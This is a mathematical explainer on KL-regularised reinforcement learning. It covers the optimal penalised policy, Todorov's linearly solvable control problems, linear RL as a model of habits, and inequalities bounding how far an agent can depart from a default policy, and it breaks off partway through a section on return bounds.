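# KL-regularised control with learned default policies as a limit on policy complexity

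## What a default policy is and what departing from it costs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. In KL-regularised control, the agent also receives a penalty for acting differently from a second policy, the default. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the default is simple or has no access to the task, the agent is penalised for whatever behaviour the task requires and the default lacks, and a high enough penalty leaves it with little such behaviour. Researchers have used this method to speed up learning, to carry skills from one task to another and to keep language models close to their earlier behaviour. It can also limit how complex a policy becomes, though how well it does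 so depends heavily on the default.

### The objective

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of alternating states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γᵗ, where t counts the steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

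Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, let the action depend on the whole history because they later hide parts of the state from the default policy. The algebra below stays the same if s stands for whatever information the agent has.

For an agent policy π and a default policy π₀, the KL divergence in state s is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) · log [ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ]

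The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is an average over the agent's own actions, so it is asymmetric. Giving up an action that the default rarely takes adds little to the divergence, while taking up such an action adds a lot. The divergence is infinite if the agent takes an action to which the default gives probability zero.

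Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, write the full objective as

E [ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − α · KL(π ‖ π₀ in state sₜ) ) ]

where the penalty coefficient α is the reward that the agent gives up per nat. The penalty applies step by step, but it has a meaning for whole episodes too. The environment contributes the same factors to a trajectory's probability whichever policy is acting, so these factors cancel in the ratio, and the log ratio for the trajectory is just the sum of the log ratios at each step. The expected undiscounted sum of the per-step divergences is therefore the divergence between the two distributions over trajectories, the trajectory KL. With γ below 1 the objective charges somewhat less than this, since late departures come at a discount.

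### The optimal policy

For a fixed default, the best policy has a formula. Take a single decision first, with reward r(a) for action a. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, start from a candidate answer p and compute how far any other policy lies from it:

p(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σₐ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/α)

Writing out KL(π ‖ p), multiplying by α and rearranging gives

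E[r] − α · KL(π ‖ π₀) = α · log Z − α · KL(π ‖ p)

The agent maximises the left side. The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals p and negative otherwise. So p is the unique optimum, and α · log Z is the best attainable value. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that this argument requires no calculus, only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

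With many decisions, a quantity Q(s,a) takes the place of the reward. Q is the reward for taking action a now plus the discounted value of everything that follows, with later penalties already subtracted. It leaves out the penalty in the current state, which depends on the whole distribution over actions there and so does not belong to any one of them. The solution becomes

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α)

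V(s) = α · log Σₐ π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/α)

V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, counting rewards minus penalties. Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. So in a problem with a last step, one can compute both by working backwards from the end. When α is very large, V is the average of Q under the default policy. As α shrinks towards zero, V approaches the largest Q among the actions the default ever takes.

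Several fields found this formula independently. Dymetman traces it from control theory in the 2000s, where it made certain problems linear, through reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, to language-model training, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

### A choice between two actions

Let the default take action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. The agent can take B more or less often, at these prices:

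| Agent's probability of B | Divergence from the default (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 2.30 |

The middle row, for instance, is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80. The last is log(1/0.1).

Suppose α is 1, action A gives a reward of 0 and action B gives a reward of 2. The default's odds on B are 1 to 9. The formula multiplies them by e², about 7.4, which raises the probability of B to 0.45. The agent's average reward is then 0.90, and subtracting the penalty for 0.41 nats of divergence leaves 0.49. Always taking B would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, a net loss, while copying the default would give 0.20 with no penalty. The best policy therefore takes the higher-reward action less than half the time. If B's reward were 4, the multiplier would be e⁴, about 55, and the probability of B would rise to 0.86.

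KL penalties accumulate along a trajectory. Suppose the agent earns the reward of 4 only by choosing B twice in a row, with no other rewards and no discounting. After the first B, it faces the choice just described, which is worth 1.85 after the penalty. The first B therefore has a Q of 1.85 rather than 4, so the agent takes it with probability 0.41 and completes the pair in about 36% of episodes, compared with 1% under the default policy.

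Only the ratio of the reward difference to α enters the formula: an advantage of 2 at α = 0.5 also gives 0.86. The value 1 is convenient for arithmetic but high by the standards of language-model training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses it as a strong stress test and gives 0.04 as a typical value when the rewards come from checkable answers. At 0.04, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by e²⁵, about 72 billion. A default's nine-to-one preference counts for nothing against that, and the penalty holds back only behaviour that the default makes fantastically improbable. (Whole answers, being long sequences of choices, often are that improbable.)

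### Uniform, fixed, learned and moving defaults

The simplest default policy chooses uniformly among the k available actions. The divergence from it is log k minus the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Penalising the divergence is therefore the same, up to a constant, as rewarding the agent for randomness, a widely used technique called entropy regularisation. With a uniform default in the two-action example, an advantage of 2 would raise the probability of B to 0.88, and always choosing B would give a divergence of only 0.69 nats. But a uniform default penalises every regularity in behaviour. A simulated robot with many joints would be penalised for walking at all, as well as for walking to a particular place. Galashov and colleagues doubt that uniform behaviour is a natural target when the action space is large.

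A fixed informative default already contains useful behaviour. The most common case today is the training of language models on human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the default is the model after supervised fine-tuning and the penalty is applied at each token (a word or piece of a word) to stop the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, find this objective in nearly all such work. The penalty limits how far training changes the model but does little to make its behaviour simple, because the default is itself a large language model with complex behaviour. Some developers drop the penalty when the reward is a reliable check of a final answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, omits it on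 the grounds that such models have to move far from where they began.

Galashov and colleagues learn the default instead. They train it to imitate the agent but withhold some of the agent's observations, such as the goal, so that the default learns how to walk but not where to go. The KL penalty then falls mainly on the goal-directed part of the behaviour. Because the agent and the default now change together, the formula above gives only the best policy for the current default.

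Trust-region methods use a KL divergence differently. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) caps the divergence between the agent's policy before an update and its policy after it. The reference is therefore the agent's own latest policy, which changes with each update. As Tirumala and colleagues put it, this kind of method limits the change in each iteration but "does not necessarily constrain the final solution".

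In the two-action example, with α = 1 and an advantage of 2, an agent with a fixed default settles at a 0.45 probability of choosing B. If the trainer instead replaces the default with the agent's latest policy and trains again, the odds of B grow by a factor of e² each time, and its probability rises from 0.45 to 0.86 to 0.98. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that k rounds with coefficient α end at the same optimum as one round with coefficient α/k. After enough rounds the original default is irrelevant, except that the agent still cannot take actions the default never takes.

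This equivalence assumes that each round reaches its optimum, and it can fail in real training. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, resetting the reference raised its win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%, and no fixed coefficient that they tried did as well. They attribute the gain to the path that the optimisation takes, through regions where the learned reward is more accurate. In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) refreshed the reference over eight rounds while a language model learned to pick the next safety test or the next step of a physics problem. The formula predicted the changes in the model's choice probabilities fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89, but only after they had fitted an effective coefficient for each task. The fitted values were 3.0 and 3.5 times the theoretical ones,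 which means that the model had moved less than it would have at the ideal optimum.

Training a system with a KL penalty does not necessarily limit its final policy, because the reference policy may be reset during training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training of reasoning models, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates dwindled, which is roughly what happens when a penalty limits the policy. To remedy this, the study periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the agent.

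### Three meanings of complexity

A policy's "complexity" can mean how much information it takes from its observations, how long its description is, or how much computation each choice requires. These three measures differ for an agent that walks through a thousand numbered rooms, each with two doors, only one of which leads on. The default policy picks a door at random.

If the correct doors in a thousand rooms alternate left and right, one sentence can describe the perfect policy. If a coin toss settled the correct door in each room, the perfect policy is a table with a thousand entries. If each room instead has a number hundreds of digits long, and the left door is correct when that number has an even count of prime factors, the description is short again, but each choice requires a very long calculation. In all three cases, the KL penalty for choosing correctly is log 2, or 0.69 nats,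 per room, relative to a default that picks each door with equal probability. The penalty is the same because it depends on the action probabilities, which don't change between cases.

The 0.69 nats measure the first kind of complexity, which is how much the action depends on the observation. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, a cognitive science study, treats a policy as a communication channel that carries information about the state to the action. The amount carried is the mutual information between states and actions, which this report calls "policy complexity" from here on. Wu and Sims (2026) show in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* that it equals the expected divergence from one particular default, the agent's own average behaviour across states.

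Other methods address description length directly. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines it as the fewest bits needed to encode the policy within a chosen class of codes. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) trades reward against a related measure, based on the shortest program that produces a given object, and proves that dynamic programming, the backward step-by-step computation described above, cannot maximise the combined objective. Dynamic programming does work with the KL penalty, because the penalty splits into one term per step, and this is a good part of its appeal. The KL penalty can still affect description length indirectly if something else keeps the default simple. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) does this by rewarding the agent for staying close to a more compressed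 policy.

The divergence measures computation even less directly. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) gives chess as a case where someone who knows all the rules still faces a hard calculation to find the quickest win. Wu and Sims model an agent's reaction time as a constant plus a multiple of the divergence. They cite classic experiments in which people took longer to respond when the choice demanded more information, but in their own simulations they assume the link and set the constants arbitrarily. An ordinary neural network of fixed size performs the same arithmetic whether its choice copies the default or departs from it by two nats. If a program searches fifty moves ahead and ends up choosing the default's move, the search adds nothing to the divergence.

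Even as a measure of information, the penalty equals policy complexity only with the right default. An agent that always takes B in the two-action example ignores its observations, so its policy complexity is zero, yet it incurs a penalty of 2.30 nats at every step. The penalty arises because the default does not always take B. It would be zero if the default were the agent's own average behaviour, as in Wu and Sims's model, since the default would then always take B as well.

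## Linearly solvable control problems, where the penalised optimum can be computed directly

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the default's probabilities by exp(Q/α), but computing it requires finding Q first. When a problem has no fixed last step, the values of neighbouring states depend on each other, so a computer usually has to approximate them iteratively. Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) described a class of problems in which this work reduces to solving one set of linear equations. Within this class, one can calculate exactly how far a KL penalty lets behaviour move from a given default. However, the class depends on a strong assumption about what the agent can control.

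### Choosing the odds of the next state

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent picks an action such as "left", which determines the probabilities of the next state. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, instead lets the agent choose these probabilities directly, writing u(x'|x) for the probability of moving from state x to state x'. The passive dynamics p(x'|x), which describe how the state moves when the agent does nothing, take the place of the default policy. On a graph, they are usually a random walk.

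The controller minimises cost, where earlier formulas maximised reward. In each state it incurs

q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) )

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x and the divergence is the control cost. The penalty coefficient is 1 here, so one unit of cost equals one nat. For any other α, divide the state costs by α first.

Without the control cost, the problem would be trivial. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out that a controller free to choose any probabilities would jump straight to the state with the lowest cost. The control cost is a divergence that heavily penalises large changes to these probabilities.

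Todorov's smallest example is a coin that is fair when left alone, with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best controller biases the coin so that heads has probability 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38. Leaving the coin alone gives an average cost of 0.50, and forcing tails every time gives a cost of 0.69 nats.

### Why the equation becomes linear

Let v(x) be the optimal cost-to-go, the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. It satisfies

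v(x) = min over u of { q(x) + KL(u ‖ p) + Σ u(x'|x) · v(x') }

The minimum is what makes such equations hard. Todorov removes it by defining the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the future cost is small. Since v = −log z, the last two terms merge into one:

KL(u ‖ p) + Σ u(x'|x) · v(x') = Σ u(x'|x) · log [ u(x'|x) / ( p(x'|x) · z(x') ) ]

As in the single decision worked out earlier, dividing the product p · z by its sum, G(x) = Σ p(x'|x) · z(x'), turns the right side into a true divergence and a term that does not depend on u:

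KL( u ‖ p · z / G ) − log G(x)

The minimum is where the divergence is zero, so the optimal transition rule is

u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) · z(x') / G(x)

With the minimum gone, v(x) = q(x) − log G(x). Changing the signs and taking exponentials gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x'|x) · z(x')

The desirability of each state is a weighted sum of the desirabilities of its possible successors, and the weights depend only on quantities given in advance.

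The general KL-regularised problem does not simplify this way. Its exp(V/α) is a sum of terms exp(Q/α), and each Q contains an average of V over possible next states. The exponential of an average differs from the average of exponentials, so the equation is not linear in exp(V/α). In Todorov's problem, the controller chooses the distribution of next states directly, so this average does not appear inside the exponential.

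### A walk between two exits

A walker moves along a row of four positions and can exit at either end. The left exit costs 0 and the right exit costs 3. The two middle positions cost nothing, and from each the walker steps left or right with equal probability.

At the exits, the desirabilities are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−3) = 0.050. Let z₁ belong to the interior state next to the free exit and z₂ to the other. The linear equations are

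z₁ = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · z₂

z₂ = 0.5 · z₁ + 0.5 · 0.050

and their solution is z₁ = 0.683 and z₂ = 0.367. The transition rule then gives the controlled odds. From the nearer state, for instance, the probability of stepping into the free exit is 0.5 · 1/0.683, or 0.73.

| | State next to the free exit | State next to the costly exit |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability | 0.683 | 0.367 |
| Controlled probability of stepping towards the free exit | 0.73 | 0.93 |
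| Chance of leaving by the free exit, uncontrolled | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Chance of leaving by the free exit, controlled | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trajectory KL (nats) | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Expected total cost, uncontrolled | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Expected total cost, controlled | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The controller pushes harder from the farther state, where one wrong step ends the walk at the costly exit. It never makes the free exit certain. From the nearer state, doing so would raise the divergence from 0.31 to 0.41 nats and reduce the expected exit cost by only 0.07.

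Todorov shows that the optimal controller gives each path its passive probability multiplied by exp(−cost of the path), up to a common factor. In the walk, only the exit affects the cost, so paths that end at the same exit keep the relative frequencies they had under the fair coin. The penalty of 0.31 nats therefore equals the divergence between the exit probabilities under the optimal control (0.98 and 0.02) and under the fair coin (0.67 and 0.33), and wandering back and forth before exiting adds nothing to it.

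Because of the same property, the controller favours plans that tolerate error: given two plans of equal length, it prefers the one that can succeed in more ways. In a graph example of Todorov's, the control cost is zero in a state where every direction is equally good and 0.6 nats in a state where only one direction works.

For larger problems of this kind, which control theorists call first-exit problems, there is one equation per interior state:

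exp(q(x)) · z(x) − Σ over interior x' of p(x'|x) · z(x') = Σ over exits x' of p(x'|x) · exp(−g(x'))

where g is the cost of each exit. Policy iteration, a standard method for ordinary decision problems, solves a similar system to evaluate one policy, improves the policy and starts again. Todorov's method needs a single solution. On a simulated car that has to climb a hill and park, it ran about ten times faster than policy iteration and reached the same performance.

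### Problems that never end

If there are no exits, the total cost grows forever and the controller minimises the average cost per step, c. The equation becomes

exp(−c) · z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x'|x) · z(x')

In matrix form this is an eigenvector problem, because multiplying z by the matrix on the right must give z shrunk by a constant factor, the eigenvalue. Todorov found in 2006 that the average cost is c = −log(largest eigenvalue). For the coin tossed forever, the largest eigenvalue is 0.684 and c is 0.38, which matches the cost of the single toss.

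Discounting makes the equation nonlinear, because a discount factor γ raises the next state's desirability, z(x'), to the power γ. Repeated substitution still converged quickly in Todorov's tests, but solutions can no longer be added together to get another solution.

*Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) and *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017) study online problems where the state costs change while the agent acts, but the passive dynamics stay fixed. The agent learns the current cost only after it has acted, as the survey *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) notes. The eigenvector equation is convenient here because it turns any estimate of the state costs directly into a policy.

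### Ordinary problems in linear form

The method also works on problems that have no natural passive dynamics. To find shortest paths in a graph, Todorov uses a random walk as the passive dynamics and gives every step a large cost ρ. The control cost in any state is at most the logarithm of 1 over its smallest passive probability (0.69 nats for two equally likely steps). As ρ grows, the control cost becomes negligible by comparison, and v/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path. On a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes, ρ = 40 recovered every path length exactly after rounding down, about five times faster than dynamic programming. But if ρ is too large, the computer cannot distinguish exp(−ρ) from zero.

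For problems with ordinary actions, Todorov looks for passive dynamics and state costs under which each action's control cost plus state cost equals its original cost. In a test with a machine that wears out and can be repaired at ten levels of expense, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the optimum, while choosing at random was 64% worse. He had no general bound on the error. The passive dynamics here are chosen to match costs, not as behaviour the machine's owner should stay close to, so a small divergence from them is little evidence that the policy is simple.

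The linear equation also gives a learning rule called Z-learning, which the controller can use when it does not know the dynamics. After each observed move from x to x', the controller shifts its estimate of z(x) a little towards exp(−q(x)) · z(x'). It can learn the optimal costs just by observing how the system moves without control. In Todorov's grid worlds, Z-learning learned faster than the standard method, Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state.

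### Adding solutions together

Because the equation is linear, a weighted sum of the solutions to two problems is also a solution, provided the problems share their passive dynamics and interior costs and differ only in their exit costs.

In the walk, two basic solutions are enough to find the desirabilities for any pair of exit costs. If the left exit has desirability 1 and the right exit 0, the interior desirabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Swapping the exit values gives 1/3 and 2/3. We then weight each solution by exp(−cost) for its exit and add the two, without solving the equations again. With left and right exit costs of 0 and 3, the state nearer the left exit has desirability 1 · 2/3 + 0.050 · 1/3 = 0.683, as before. With costs of 1 and 0, its desirability is 0.368 · 2/3 + 1 · 1/3 = 0.579.

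The exit costs combine as −log Σ wᵢ · exp(−gᵢ), which is low wherever any one of the component costs is low. Composition therefore suits a task such as reaching either of two goals. It gives no shortcut when the new exit costs are a sum or an average of the old ones. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov applies the idea to human arm movements. He combines solutions for quadratic final costs into solutions for final costs of other shapes. The quadratic solutions have an explicit form when the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian.

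*The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) stores the basic solutions in a table with one row per interior state and one column per exit. For the walk, the table would hold the fractions 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Esterhuysen and Jonsson prove that an agent can learn the table from samples of the default behaviour. Multiplying it by the exponentiated exit rewards gives the solution for any new set of exit rewards. In a four-room grid world with several goals, the table transferred to new rewards better than successor features, a method that reuses policies from earlier tasks.

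It did about as well as the default features in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025), which describe exits by chosen features and do not need a separate column for each exit. Tse and colleagues also note that such reuse is limited because a change in reward at an interior state changes the stored quantities, and the agent has to learn them again.

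### Path-integral control

Substituting the linear equation into itself again and again gives

z(x) = average over uncontrolled paths from x of exp(−total state cost of the path)

One can therefore estimate the optimal cost by running the system many times without control. In the walk, two thirds of the runs from the nearer state cost 0 and one third cost 3, so the average of exp(−cost) is 0.667 + 0.333 · 0.050, again 0.683. The estimate becomes unreliable if low-cost outcomes are so rare that almost no run reaches one.

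Hilbert Kappen had used this approach in 2005 for continuous-time systems. In path-integral control, noise of size σ pushes the system, and the controller adds a push u that acts in the same directions as the noise. This added push shifts the distribution of next states without changing its shape. Over a short time h, the divergence between the shifted and unshifted distributions is h · u²/(2σ²), which is the quadratic energy cost. Todorov shows that these problems are limits of his discrete ones as the time step shrinks.

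The formula also makes the control penalty larger when the noise is smaller. A push of 1 for one unit of time incurs a penalty of 0.5 nats if σ is 1 and 50 nats if σ is 0.1. Todorov lists this coupling among the limitations of his framework, since a designer may want a system with little noise and a small control penalty.

### When the controller cannot load the dice

All of these exact solutions require that the controller can set the odds of the next state. A walker that normally tosses a coin to decide where to step can do this, because it can choose its steps instead. If gusts of wind decide the steps, the walker cannot change those odds, and the expected cost from the nearer state stays at 1.00, whatever the equations give.

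*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) presents a small task that shows the error. One first move leads to a gamble that gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, whichever action the agent takes. The other leads to a state with a higher average value. The linear method picks the gamble. With α = 1, it values the gamble at log(0.5 · e¹⁰ + 0.5 · e⁻¹⁰), or 9.3, although the true average is 0, because it treats the random outcome as one the agent could control with a KL penalty of about 0.7 nats. This value falls to 4.3 at α = 10 and to 0.5 at α = 100. A larger α therefore shrinks the error, but it also keeps the agent closer to the default everywhere else.

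Esterhuysen and Jonsson state the assumption openly. They require that some real policy can produce every reweighted set of transitions, and they give deterministic problems as a case where this holds. Tse and colleagues derive a version in which rewards depend on actions and the agent reads off an ordinary action policy. That version stays linear because its equation averages over the environment's random outcomes inside the logarithm:

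Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α · log E [ Σ π₀(a'|s') · exp(Q(s',a')/α) ]

The general KL-regularised problem takes the average outside the logarithm. The general and linear versions agree when each action has only one possible result. When results are random, the linear version overestimates the value, and it would give the ±10 gamble the same 9.3.

In continuous spaces, the assumption that the controller can freely choose the next state's distribution fails even for simple systems. Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, consider a system in which noise is added to the control signal at every step. The controller must act before the noise arrives, so it can move the centre of the next state's distribution but cannot reduce the spread the noise adds. They prove that a controller could produce Todorov's optimal transitions if it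 knew the noise before choosing its signal, so assuming free choice amounts to giving the controller this knowledge. Shorter time steps reduce the resulting error in systems derived from continuous-time ones, but Ito and Kashima know of no comparable analysis for systems defined in discrete time from the start.

Their remedy is to make the real system respond only to the control signal and to use the same system driven by random signals as the reference. The best policy multiplies the probability of each random signal by the desirability of the state it leads to. The random signal thus acts as a default policy over actions, and the equation is linear again without any foresight. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the best policy is the standard engineering solution plus Gaussian noise. In a simulation of a pole hinged on a cart, the policy kept the pole balanced around the upright position,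 using desirabilities estimated from 5,000 sampled runs. However, the reformulation assumes that the controlled system contains no randomness apart from what the controller supplies, so it still excludes wind that the controller cannot reproduce. Dvijotham and Todorov report in *Linearly Solvable Markov Games* that an extension to two-player games can apply to any noisy dynamical system.

By contrast, the controller cannot make a transition that has zero probability under the passive dynamics. Todorov welcomes this restriction because it stops the controller from jumping through walls or straight to the goal. But any positive probability removes it. Making a one-in-a-million transition certain incurs a KL penalty of 13.8 nats, and the controller will do so if the reward is much larger in the same units. Tse and colleagues require the default to give every action a positive probability, so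 only the KL penalty limits their controller.

### Linear reinforcement learning as a model of habits

The neuroscientists Piray and Daw use the linear equations to model how brains plan. In their linear reinforcement learning, the default policy is usually fixed and uniform over the neighbouring states. In the model, the brain stores one matrix, the default representation, which records how close every interior state is to every other under the default policy, taking into account the costs along the way. This matrix is the inverse of the one on the left of the first-exit equations. Multiplying it by the one-step probabilities of reaching each goal and by the exponentiated goal rewards gives the optimal values, so when a goal's reward changes, only the multiplication has to be redone.

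The older successor representation records how often the agent will visit each state under its current policy, so it goes out of date when the goals change and the policy changes with them. A map based on a fixed default policy remains valid when the goals change. In Piray and Daw's simulations, this map gave the shortest path between every pair of states in a 10 × 10 maze. On decision trees seven levels deep with random costs, its average cost was close to optimal.

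The model also reproduces a classic result with rats. The animals first explored a maze with two rewarding boxes and then received shocks in one of them. On the next trial, they avoided the path to that box, although they had not walked it since the shock. In the model, the shock changes only the reward at one exit, so the stored matrix still gives the new plan immediately. Blocking a corridor changes the matrix, but a small correction updates it without a full recalculation.

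Piray and Daw suggest that grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations, encode such a matrix. In one experiment they cite, walls that forced rats to run in a hairpin pattern changed the grid cells' activity, while training rats to run the same pattern in an open space did not. This result fits a map that depends on the environment and a fixed default policy, and counts against a successor representation that depends on current behaviour. However, any map that is unaffected by learned routes would also fit the result.

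The penalty that makes planning easy also biases it toward the default policy. When Piray and Daw slowly updated the default toward the agent's past choices, the agent developed habits. They trained it for 1,000 episodes to reach a goal in one of four connected rooms and then moved the goal. The trained default helped if the new goal was in the same room. If it was in another room, the agent kept entering the old room first and did worse than an agent with a uniform default.

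The Stroop effect has a similar explanation in the model. When people have to name the colour of the ink in which another colour's name is printed, they tend to read the word instead. Reading is the more common response, so the default favours it and naming the ink incurs a larger divergence. Offering money for correct answers reduces the errors, as expected if people weigh reward against a penalty. The model also explains why animals that have learned to associate a signal with a certain food press the lever for that food when they get the signal, even if they are full. The signal shifts the default towards that outcome, and with no reward at stake the agent follows the default.

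These biases are weaker evidence for the theory than the replanning results. As Piray and Daw acknowledge, the biases follow from the penalty alone and would appear in an agent that did no planning. The biases also fade as α approaches zero, but Piray and Daw argue that limited numerical precision would keep a brain from using a very small α. The method multiplies very small probabilities by exponentiated rewards, and with a tiny α those numbers would exceed the range of firing rates that neurons can produce.

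## How much control a given penalty or budget allows

Few problems are linearly solvable, but one can bound the agent's behaviour without solving the control problem. If the default is fixed, every episode ends after finitely many steps and there is no discounting, a few inequalities bound how far the agent departs from the default and what it can achieve by departing. They hold even if the environment contains randomness that the agent cannot control.

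### From single steps to whole episodes

The trajectory KL is a sum over steps, because the environment's factors are the same under both policies and cancel. With E_π for the average over the agent's own trajectories, this chain rule reads

trajectory KL = E_π [ Σₜ KL(π ‖ π₀ in state sₜ) ]

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) defines trajectory KL as the right side. Because the average runs over states the agent visits, a departure in a state the agent reaches in 1% of episodes adds only 1% of its nats to the total. The sum also shows how much each step of an episode contributes. When Tirumala and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk to a series of targets, the per-step divergence was low while the humanoid walked and spiked each time a new target appeared and it had to turn.

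The inequality for rare events also relies on the data-processing inequality. If we record only some result of each trajectory, such as where it ended or whether a vase broke, the KL divergence between the agent's distribution of results and the default's is at most the trajectory KL, because discarding detail cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

### The gain in return, divided by α

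Write J(π) for the expected return without the penalty. The agent can always copy the default, which earns J(π₀) and incurs no penalty. The best policy π* must do at least as well:

J(π*) − α · KL(π* ‖ π₀) ≥ J(π₀)

Rearranging gives

KL(π* ‖ π₀) ≤ ( J(π*) − J(π₀) ) / α

The agent's KL penalty for departing from the default policy is at most the extra return it gains by doing so. This holds for any policy that scores at least as well as the default on the penalised objective, even if training has not reached the optimum.

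If returns lie between 0 and 1, the trajectory KL is at most 1/α. This bound is 1 nat at α = 1 and 25 nats at α = 0.04, the value typical of language-model training with checkable answers. With 25 nats, an agent can always do something that the default policy does once in 72 billion episodes.

When the environment has no randomness of its own, one can work out how loose the inequality is. Language models are such a case, since each action just adds a token to the text. The best policy then gives each trajectory its default probability multiplied by exp(return/α), up to a common factor, as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives. Averaging the log ratio under each of the two policies and combining the results gives

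KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*) = ( J(π*) − J(π₀) ) / α

So the bound exceeds the actual divergence by exactly the divergence in the reverse direction. In the two-action example with α = 1 and a reward of 2 for action B, the expected reward rises from 0.20 to 0.90. The two divergences are 0.41 and 0.29 nats, which add up to the gain of 0.70.

Comparing π* with some other policy π′ instead of the default gives a limit on what the penalty can prevent:

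J(π*) ≥ J(π′) − α · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

If an excellent policy lies within 2 nats of the default, a KL penalty with coefficient α reduces the agent's return by at most 2α relative to that policy. A default that closely imitates an expert can therefore speed up learning with little loss in performance.

### How likely a rare event can become

Suppose an event has probability p under the default and q under the agent, and the trajectory KL is at most B nats. Recording only whether the event happened reduces each policy to a biased coin, so by the data-processing inequality

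q · ln(q/p) + (1−q) · ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ) ≤ B

The terms q · ln q and (1−q) · ln(1−q) add up to at least −ln 2, and the term with 1−p is never negative. Dropping the latter leaves q · ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ B, or

q ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove this as a version of Fano's inequality, a standard tool for putting an upper limit on how often any statistical test can pick the right hypothesis. The table compares the simple formula with the exact limit, found by solving the two-coin inequality numerically.

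| KL budget (nats) | Event of 1 in 1,000: exact limit | Event of 1 in 1,000: formula | Event of 1 in a million: exact limit | Event of 1 in a million: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1 | no limit | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Making the event certain takes ln(1/p) nats, which is 6.9 for the first event and 13.8 for the second.

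Even a budget of 1 nat lets an agent raise the frequency of an event from one episode in a million under the default policy to nearly one in ten, a factor of about 95,000. Limiting the event to one episode in a thousand would take a budget of about 0.006 nats. The simple formula is too loose to use for budgets that small, because it gives a probability of 0.05 even when the budget is zero.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues also prove the inequality for averages over many pairs of distributions, each with its own event. Suppose each episode has one of 1,000 goals, and a default policy that does not receive the goal as input reaches the right one once in 1,000 episodes. An agent whose divergence from the default averages 1 nat can then reach its goal in at most 22% of episodes, and an agent that always reaches its goal needs an average divergence of at least 6.9 nats.

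### How much extra return a budget can buy

The single-decision formula already contains a limit on return. It gives α · log Z as the best attainable value of reward minus penalty, so no policy can do better. With α = 1 and any function f of the trajectory in place of the reward, this becomes the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[ exp(f) ]

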